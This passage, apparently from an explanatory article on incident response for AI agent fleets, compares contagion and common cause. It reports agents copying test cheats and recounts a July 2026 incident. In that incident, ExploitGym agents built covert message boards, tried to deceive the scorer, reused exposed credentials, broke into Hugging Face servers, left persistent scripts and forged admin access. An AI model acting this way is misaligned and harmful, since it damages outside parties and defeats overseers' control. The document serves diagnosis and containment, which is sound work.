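Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. As with the live teams, nobody assigned which neighbors would cheat. Vaid drew the links, so agents did not choose neighbors like themselves, but neighbors can still resemble each other because they see some of the same code. Influence can also run from an agent to its neighbor. If an agent cheats, its neighbor copies it, and the first agent cheats again, the neighbor will look like a cause of the second cheat.

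Most of the cheating in the first round did not come from a neighbor's cheat. A planted cheater had at most six live neighbors among a network's 191 live agents. An 11 percent rate means about 21 cheaters, so at least 15 of them had seen no cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may explain some of this cheating. In a smaller experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. This influence is a version of Manski's contextual interaction, so it counts as contagion although no cheater was involved.

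On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even with a cheater planted among them. The same model in the same kind of network had produced a growing outbreak of cheating on the first problem. So the chance that an agent adopts a cheat depends on the task as well as the model's weights, and a rate measured on one problem does not reliably predict the rate on another.

### Which models copy

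When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so its true copying rate on such tasks is at most about 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Seeing an accepted cheat raised cheating in all the OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different order in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models to fool the software that ran the tests, then showed other models the resulting code as a teammate's work. After seeing three examples from the most effective source model, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 52 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent, and GPT-5.5 in under 1 percent.

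A low rate of cheating can reflect a lack of ability rather than good behavior. Hu and colleagues point out that copying a cheat takes both the willingness to use it and the ability to recognize and reproduce it, and most of the open models they tested copied almost nothing. Lack of ability seems unlikely for GPT-5.5, a strong model that cheated in 15 to 25 percent of cases when it got error messages after a failed attempt and could try again. Inability does not explain Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's tests either, because the model identified the faulty test every time. The two studies used different versions of Claude and different cheats, so they do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general ranking of companies.

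Vaid's paper is a first-version preprint without peer review. Every task is a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheats arise in fleets of agents in actual use. Language models made the final judgment of which flagged submissions were cheats, though without knowing which experimental condition each came from.

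### Cutting the channel in a live fleet

An operator can apply the two-stage design to a working fleet by disconnecting random subsets of agents from the channel they share. Suppose 2,000 agents work in 40 groups of 50, each group has its own message board, and all agents draw tasks at random from one pool. The operator disconnects 10 randomly chosen agents in each of 20 randomly chosen groups, and 40 in each of the other 20. A disconnected agent can't post or read other agents' posts. It sees a board with only the operator's notices instead of an error message.

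| Share of group disconnected | Disconnected agents that cheat | Connected agents that cheat | All agents that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 30% | 25.2% |
| 80% | 6% | 14% | 7.6% |

The 6 percent estimates what agents do without influence from others, which is the part a common cause can explain. The indirect effect, the gap between connected agents in the two kinds of group, is 16 points. If a common cause explained everything, all the rates would be about the same.

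The first column of results also serves as a check on the design. An agent that reads nothing from its teammates should cheat at the same rate however many of them are connected. If the disconnected agents cheated 6 percent of the time in one kind of group and 15 percent in the other, the likely reason would be a path of influence that the operator had not closed.

Adding groups increases the effective sample size more than enlarging them does. If the outcomes of connected agents in the same group correlate at 0.3, the 800 connected agents in the first row provide about as much information as 63 independent ones, and the 16-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

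Disconnecting agents from a shared board can hide contagion because the board also carries useful advice. Agents that lose this advice may get stuck more often and cheat for that reason. The operator should therefore compare how many problems each group solves honestly. If the disconnected agents solve far fewer, their cheating rate overstates how often connected agents would cheat if they lost only the posts about cheats.

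Two-stage trials are rare in vaccine research, according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*. They should be easier with agents, since an operator can create as many groups as the budget allows. But an operator who has just discovered cheating may not want to leave any agent connected just to take a measurement.

The Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea and Sierra Leone offers a compromise. As Halloran describes it, researchers grouped each confirmed patient's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, into a ring. They then randomly assigned each ring to be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later. Among cases that appeared ten or more days after the random assignment, none were in people vaccinated immediately and 16 were in the delayed rings.

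For agents, the software could list each cheater's ring, meaning every agent that can open the cheater's notes and every agent that can open those agents' notes. It could then randomly choose whether to block the ring's access to one another's notes immediately or an hour later. Agents that read the notes before this random assignment may cheat in either case, so the comparison should leave them out. If a broken test program is causing the cheating, the remaining agents in both groups of rings will cheat equally often during that hour.

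## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, tested against both explanations

Two accounts of the attack came out on August 26, 2026. One is based on six days that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts. The other is OpenAI's own technical report. The accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and drew on METR's findings.

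### From an impossible task to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by submitting a hidden string called the flag. On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and many ran for days. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But they all installed software from the same package store, Artifactory, where they could see traces of each other's requests.

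About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

On July 8 an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could create folders in the store, so at about 23:00 UTC it posted the first message, a folder name asking other agents for help. By July 13, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

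Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive OpenAI's scorer, though it did not check transcripts and would have passed them. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked.

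On July 10, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. At about 04:40 the next morning, it found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By about 16:00, one agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. About 700 agents had taken part by the time Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

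### What the agents had in common

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. If both figures are right, models got correct flags on some 70 to 160 of the impossible tasks without using the intended flaw.

Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, and the other 700 made up 7 percent. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that a shared condition, an apparently hopeless task, largely determined which agents arrived at the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. That finding is harder to interpret, because a longer run gives an agent more time both to exhaust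 its honest options and to come across other agents' messages.

The copies also had habits from training. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and training rewarded them when this solved the task. In rare cases, agents also learned to leave each other notes when they had been given no way to communicate. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly level during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behavior grew out of exercises that taught agents to cooperate through an official tool.

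Part of this common cause may have begun as contagion. The research model was in training while an earlier message board existed, and agents that found notes from other agents sometimes inferred that they could work together. Training then reinforced the behavior. By July, a new copy of the model could have the habit in its weights without having read any messages.

Agents started such boards several times.

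| Date (2026) | How agents left messages | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Files in the package store | An agent in training asked for a file that its task required |
| June 17 | Two-way messages on a second copy of the store | Agents were already using the first copy as a board |
| July 8, by 17:00 UTC | Requests for web pages with made-up names | OpenAI had replaced the store two days earlier |
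| July 8, about 23:00 UTC | Folder names | The founder did not know about the board that agents had started about five hours earlier |

OpenAI's timeline puts the first message sent by folder name at 16:01 on July 8, seven hours earlier than METR's. PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create folders and sent its first message about seven hours later, so OpenAI may have counted one of PHASEONE10841's test folders as a message.

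Replacing the store was the closest thing in the incident to an experiment, because it erased all the messages while the weights and the benchmark stayed the same. Heavy agent traffic had crashed the old store on July 4, and OpenAI brought a new one online on July 6. Agents resumed work on the evening of July 7 and were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours, so they did not need the old messages to start a new board.

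But the board's return shows only that some agent in a very large fleet is likely to start one. If 20,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of founding a board, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one did, even though the expected number of founders would be only two. The board's return is good evidence of a common cause for its founding, but weak evidence about why 1,200 agents used it.

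The tendency may not be specific to one company's models. Anderson mentions an August report by the UK's AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

OpenAI has also changed the shared conditions deliberately. After the incident, it built a test of how often agents break into surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. This supports a common cause, but how much that cause explains depends on the original rate, which OpenAI does not give. An original rate of 50 percent would mean that copies often break in under test conditions, while a rate of 0.1 percent would mean that only about 20 agents in a fleet of 20,000 would do so. OpenAI also does not say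 whether the agents in this test could read each other's messages.

### What passed between the agents

Three hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, 53 agents had posted on the board it founded. PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, but METR thinks it did not fully understand its own role in inspiring them. If METR is right, PHASEONE10841 mistook contagion for a common cause. It may still have been partly right, since agents that start at about the same time may also get stuck at about the same time.

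The form of the messages supports METR's interpretation. Agents on this board consistently began their messages with "zz", which put them at the top of the list that other agents saw. METR suggests that PHASEONE10841 got the idea from an existing entry called "zzhacked". The messages METR quotes from the earlier board do not have the prefix, although agents in the same set of runs wrote them, so the agents on the main board probably copied it from each other. But agents might also have chosen it independently for its effect on sorting, so it is weaker evidence than a useless prefix would be.

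A later convention, the personal mailbox, shows why transcripts matter. On July 9 an agent made a folder where others could leave it replies, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, also struggling with the length of the main list, made one too. Based on that agent's reasoning, METR believes it came up with the idea independently. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours later, and within seven minutes a different agent had inspected it, reasoned that it would use this "new convention" and made its own. Someone who saw only the folder names would probably have concluded that the idea had spread from the first mailbox to all the others.

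The best evidence of contagion comes from 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 percent of them quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation was about 20 percent before 38148c confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's server, then rose steeply, although the agents' weights and tasks had not changed.

Independent discovery could not have produced this rise. By the start of the attack, the 533 agents had spent at least 2,132 agent-hours on the board (533 × 4) and had found this weakness once. At that rate, they would have found it about three more times in the next 12 hours, but roughly 370 of them joined the attack. Only hours before the attack, around midnight, waves of resets had returned many agents' machines to an earlier state, and a shared event like this could in principle have prompted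 them all to change course. But a reset could not have given agents a method for reading files on a Hugging Face server.

Some agents also used information they could hardly have obtained on their own. The credentials 38148c posted on July 10 came from a public dataset, so another agent might have found them independently. But an agent could get credentials from inside Hugging Face's servers only by breaking in or from another agent. OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took one of these credentials from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

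Stored text even reached agents running on a different model. On July 13, agents stole a key that let them forge administrator credentials for the package store. Six days later, agents on another unreleased OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The new agents may have been inclined to look for such material anyway, but the material they used came from the earlier agents.

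The agents' stated reasons are weaker evidence. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on July 11, allowing several labels for each. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as hoping to find solutions or earlier transcripts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group, so at most 46 gave either kind of reason. The other 54 or more could still be cases of contagion, because an agent that learned of an opportunity from the board might mention only what it hoped to gain.

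### Agents missing from the data

METR analyzed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had selected nearly 1,200 of them by searching for the board's location in the store and for the "zz" prefix, which picked out agents that had been exposed to the board. The other hundred or so came from an earlier search for signs of the intrusion, which selected agents mainly for their behavior. Neither search provides a comparison group of ordinary agents that never saw the board.

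| | Joined the attack | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Used the main board | About 700 | About 500 |
| Never used it | No count in either report | No count in either report |

Many of the 500 had probably stopped running before the attack began, so the top row doesn't cleanly measure how persuasive the messages were. Without the bottom row, we also can't say how a typical agent would have reacted. The share joining could have been as low as 3.5 percent (700 in 20,000), if the fleet had 20,000 agents and all of them had seen the posts about Hugging Face, or it could have been close to 100 percent.

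The agents on the board were not typical because they were self-selected, which is the confounding by hidden traits that Shalizi and Thomas describe. The concentration of unsolved tasks supports Anderson's view that they were already looking for a way around their task when they found the board. He adds that this self-selection may explain why no agent appears to have tried to report or stop the attack. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. In Google DeepMind's mathematics swarm, where all 100 agents had the bulletin board from the start, 24 percent raised the alarm. The two cases also involved different models and tasks, so self-selection may explain only part of the difference.

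The before-and-after comparison of the 533 agents avoids some of this difficulty because each agent serves as its own control, but it covers only agents that had already chosen to use the board.

The timing evidence is also imprecise. The transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times, so METR estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. But the worst was off by about nine hours, and the test overrepresented stretches with many clock readings. Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for a surge that lasted hours, but they could reverse the order of two posts that appeared a minute apart and make the wrong agent look like the source.

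At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same time. All 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed the runs. Activity then dropped sharply. The drop is not good evidence that the attack depended on its coordinators or that the agents had lost interest, because so many ordinary participants disappeared too.

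OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so METR could not query it or replay any of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol remains available, and agents running on it produced 122 of the transcripts. Replaying those runs could show how much the messages influenced Sol, but not how much they influenced the research model.

METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. The counts of motives and participants are therefore less certain than their precision suggests. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records that the agents had created, though the ones METR found were small and obvious.

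### The urge to cheat, the channel and the target

The urge to cheat probably had a common cause. PHASEONE10841 was looking for a way around its task before it had contacted anyone, and most of the agents that found its board seem to have been doing the same. Messages may have made them more determined. OpenAI could measure this effect by running new copies on the same tasks in a sealed environment, each with its own package store, and counting how many try to get around the scorer. It could also read the transcripts of July agents that never reached a board. If those with unsolved tasks tried to cheat about as often as the agents on the board, the messages added little to the urge to cheat.

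Both explanations are needed to account for the channel. A shared tendency led at least two agents to start a board separately on July 8, while most of the others joined one that already existed. An experiment could estimate each part by randomly giving some agents a private store and putting the rest in groups that share one. An agent with a private store can still leave a message for others, although nobody will answer. If 1 in 10,000 of these agents leaves a message, but 1 in 20 of the agents with a shared store ends up using a board, nearly all board use depends on finding other agents' messages. If the rates are similar, the agents would have tried to communicate without finding any messages.

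Contagion best explains the choice of target, because most of the 533 agents joined the attack only after 38148c's discovery. But Hugging Face hosts many benchmarks, so copies of a model could easily think of it independently, and the idea of looking there was not new. In May, an agent that needed a missing file guessed that it might have come from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's exposed credential. Other agents used six such credentials later that month, though OpenAI has no evidence that this later activity was connected to the July attack. One agent's reasoning, which METR quotes, included both common cause and contagion: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

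OpenAI could help fill the bottom row of the table by searching the transcripts of agents that never used a board for attempts to break into Hugging Face between July 8 and July 13. METR has already traced many messages to their writers and readers, so investigators could also check whether each of the 533 agents read about the discovery before it first acted against Hugging Face, and whether agents that read about it later joined later.

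A more conclusive test would replay the 533 agents from just before the discovery appeared on the board, with and without the posts about it. Only OpenAI could do this with the research model, and it would need an imitation of Hugging Face. If few agents attacked without the posts, the posts were necessary for most of the agents that attacked with them. If many still found a way in without the posts, the posts mainly affected when agents attacked and which method they used.

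## How the diagnosis changes the response to an incident

Operators usually have to respond to an incident before anyone can run such replays. On June 27, 2026, eleven days before the main message board appeared, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to agents scanning its research network. According to OpenAI, the staff traced the scans to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Whether that advice was good depends partly on why the agents were misbehaving, because closing a channel, correcting a task and withdrawing a model each prevent only some failures.

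### What each diagnosis calls for

| Diagnosis | First step | Next steps | Agents it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Close the channel the agents share | Isolate agents that misbehaved or read their output, clear shared files and memory, trace who read what | Readers, and agents that could become readers |
| Common cause in the surroundings | Withdraw the page, prompt, tool or task | Correct it and test the correction on fresh copies | Every agent that might encounter it, connected or not |
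| Common cause in the weights | Pause every copy | Return to an earlier version of the model, or retrain it | Every copy, and models trained from it |
| Both | Pause every copy | Close the channel, clear stored text, correct the trigger, restart a few agents before the rest | The whole fleet |

If the misbehavior spread by contagion, the operator has to isolate all agents that have read the message, even those that still behave well, because an agent may act on it long afterward. In the simulated town described earlier, one agent returned to a phishing link 46 hours after the campaign ended.

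Pausing every copy can be difficult. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work on the research model's family, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped training and running models derived from it. On July 29 the company found one more version, which few people used, and shut it down.

Pausing agents also does not stop programs they have left running. During the attack, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. METR describes "trip-wires" that agents set up to send information back to the board after their runs had ended.

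When both causes are at work and the operator cannot pause the fleet, the operator should usually close the channel first, because contagion can keep growing while a trigger remains a single source. The operator can also close a channel without knowing which message caused the misbehavior, but has to identify a trigger before withdrawing it. The operator should withdraw the trigger first if it is already known and makes most agents misbehave on its own.

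### Two incomplete responses

One mistake is to clear the channel and leave the cause in place. Suppose a careless prompt gives each of 1,000 agents a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of starting a board for swapping cheats, and each board draws in 300 agents. The fleet would start about one board a day, so deleting a board would gain the operator about a day. Correcting the prompt might reduce the chance tenfold, to an average of one board every ten days. But each board would still draw in 300 agents unless the operator also closed the channel or made the agents less receptive.

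OpenAI's security staff did something similar in early July, though not to treat contagion. They rebuilt the package store because agents had taken it over, and OpenAI says clearing the message board was a side effect. They also removed a shared password and blocked the flaw that agents had used to gain control. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. The evaluations then resumed with the same model and the same unsolved tasks, and the board was back on July 8. Another team had seen an agent using such a board in late May, but the leaders handling the July response did not realize what the messages meant.

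The opposite mistake is to fix the common cause but leave tainted text behind. Suppose a bad prompt led agents to save a forbidden shortcut in their memory files. The operator restores the old prompt and restarts the fleet, but 50 of 1,000 files still contain the shortcut, and agents that load one use it 20 percent of the time. About ten agents will then misbehave even though the prompt is good. If each case leads to 0.5 further cases on average, the total will be about 20, and if each leads to 1.5, a new outbreak is likely. Because the misbehavior continues after the prompt is fixed, the operator may also wrongly conclude that the prompt was never to blame.

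Changing the model may not help either. The agents that regained administrator access on July 19 ran on a different model from those that had left the keys behind. Resetting agents is also not enough if the board is left intact. METR notes that a container reset returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, where the agent could find them again.

A thorough cleanup therefore covers memory files, shared folders, software caches, saved summaries, accounts and passwords, after someone has copied them as evidence. On July 20 OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Paused agents still have the bad message in their contexts, so the operator should resume them from a point before they read it, or start fresh copies.

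### Pausing before the diagnosis is known

Suppose 40 of 1,000 agents have misbehaved, and finding out why will take four hours. The operator makes these assumptions:

- Each further case costs $1,000 to clean up.
- Pausing every agent for four hours costs $50,000 in lost work, and closing the channel costs $5,000.
- If the operator does nothing, 300 more agents will misbehave under contagion and 200 more under a common cause.
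- Closing the channel reduces the 300 to 10, which had already read a message, and does not change the 200.
- Nobody has identified a trigger, so the operator cannot withdraw one.

| Response | Loss if contagion | Loss if common cause | Expected loss at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $300,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Close the channel | $15,000 | $205,000 | $110,000 |
| Pause every agent | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

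Pausing is the best choice unless the operator is at least 82 percent sure that the cause is contagion. If the cause does turn out to be contagion, another response would have led to a smaller loss, but pausing limits the loss from a wrong guess.

The best response depends heavily on the cost of each case. At $100 a case, closing the channel has an expected loss of $15,500, and pausing is the most expensive of the three responses. At $10,000 a case, pausing is cheaper than closing the channel even if the operator is certain of contagion, because the ten agents that have already read a message would cost $100,000. A case of copying answers on an internal test probably costs closer to $100, while a break-in to another company's servers costs well over $10,000.

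A pause also preserves evidence if the operator saves each agent's context. Ending the runs without saving those contexts destroys much of what an investigator would need.

### Responses that also test the cause

Some responses both contain an incident and help diagnose it. The operator can run a quick version of the live-fleet experiment described earlier, closing the channel for a random half of the agents that have neither misbehaved nor read a suspect message. If 40 of the 500 connected agents cheat in the next hour and only 4 of the 500 disconnected ones do, the channel accounts for most of the cheating. If the counts are 25 and 22, the operator should look for a shared trigger and stop relying on closing the channel to contain the incident. Starting fresh copies with no access to the channel gives a similar comparison.

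The objection is that the operator knowingly leaves half the fleet exposed. If those agents attack outsiders, the victims have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Leaving half the fleet connected can also be expensive. If the 300 cases in the example arrived evenly over four hours, the connected half would produce about 37 in the first hour. At $1,000 each, those cases would cost about three-quarters as much as pausing the whole fleet.

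Closing one communication route for half of a fleet might still leave both halves in contact. In the July incident, METR found that agents used the main board, left messages in other parts of the package store, and passed files through outside services.

A safer version pauses the real fleet and simulates the untouched half. The operator starts fresh copies in a sealed environment and gives some a copy of the board and others an empty one. Varying the suspected trigger as well gives four groups. With 100 copies in each, the number that cheat might be:

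| | Copy of the board | Empty board |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 55 | 12 |
| Corrected task | 20 | 1 |

In this example, clearing the board would prevent 43 of the 55 cases, leaving 12, and correcting the task would prevent 35, leaving 20. The joint risk formula used earlier predicts about 29 cases if the board and the task acted independently, so here each makes the other more dangerous. The operator should fix both. With groups of this size, the difference between 12 and 20 is too small to settle which fix should come first.

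A copied board may be less persuasive than the original because other agents can't reply on it. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. To reproduce such exchanges, the operator would have to let groups of fresh copies of the agent share a live board inside the sealed environment.

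Within hours on July 20, OpenAI staff disabled the board, blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and sharply reduced network access. They shut down the model over the following days. This was sensible containment, but because the changes came so close together, the end of the misbehavior does not show which change mattered.

### Records to keep beforehand

These tests and comparisons need records that an operator has to start keeping before an incident. METR's experience shows what happens when some of those records are missing.

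- Read logs should record which agent read which item and when. METR relied on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, but it had to work this out from transcripts.
- Each action needs its own time. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct these times within the limits of time and computing power.
- The operator should save each agent's context regularly, and always before a summary or reset replaces it. Most of METR's transcripts lacked some activity, partly because of resets, and together they covered a bit over 90 percent of what agents did on the board.
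- Copies of shared storage belong somewhere agents cannot reach. OpenAI copied the board for METR on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the system that ran it, so METR could not rule out that they had altered it.
- A version history should show when anyone changed the model, prompt, tools or tasks. If failures began at noon, an investigator needs to know that someone edited the prompt at 11:50.
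- Investigators need continued access to the model, through a sealed environment if the developer has locked its weights away.

The operator should keep the same records for agents that behaved well, since they provide the comparison group.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses. It sorts the causes of incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as malicious instructions in the agent's input, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. This classification alone cannot distinguish contagion from a common cause, because a malicious instruction is a contextual factor whether it came from another agent or from a web page that every agent opened. To distinguish them, the logs must also record the author of each text in an agent's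 input.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

On July 28, 2026, METR proposed that AI companies keep records of incidents like the Hugging Face attack and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to establish what happened, whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and whether the planned fixes would address the causes.

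To investigate an incident, METR asks to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. Ablation tests would go further by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. Since a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR suggests publishing narrower findings first.

The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation that produced the August report. METR received transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but it could not run the main model. The investigation's scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The published evidence that training caused the research model's habits therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which makes a common cause harder to check independently than the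 messages on the board.

### What companies have announced

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, August 18, 2026). On August 26 it announced longer-term changes that address both common cause and contagion. It is training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, which should weaken the common cause. It is also isolating workloads more strictly and building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which should make them less receptive to each other's messages.

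OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

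For the most severe alerts, OpenAI staff must pause the relevant activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the pause could come up to an hour after detection. If cases doubled every half hour, they would quadruple in that time. In Google DeepMind's mathematics swarm, the whole burst of cheating lasted 27 minutes.

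Deciding what counts as "the relevant activity" also requires a provisional diagnosis. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. Halting by task would suit a faulty benchmark, and halting by type of agent would suit a fault in one model's weights. But agents that read the same message can belong to different workloads and run on different models, so responders would need read logs to identify and stop all of them.

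OpenAI is also writing rules on who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The rules will require staff to escalate a case if they see signs such as unauthorized coordination between agents. Under such a rule, the June 27 discovery would have gone to more senior staff, who might still have let the evaluation continue.

Outsiders have also pressed for more disclosure. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24. At a US Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president argued that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

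Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators. Co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated the commitment on November 5, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He was responding to a METR report on how fast Anthropic's research is advancing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* distinguishes that report from METR's work on the hacking incidents. Evaluators already working inside a company could check, before an incident, whether it keeps the read logs and saved contexts that responders would need.
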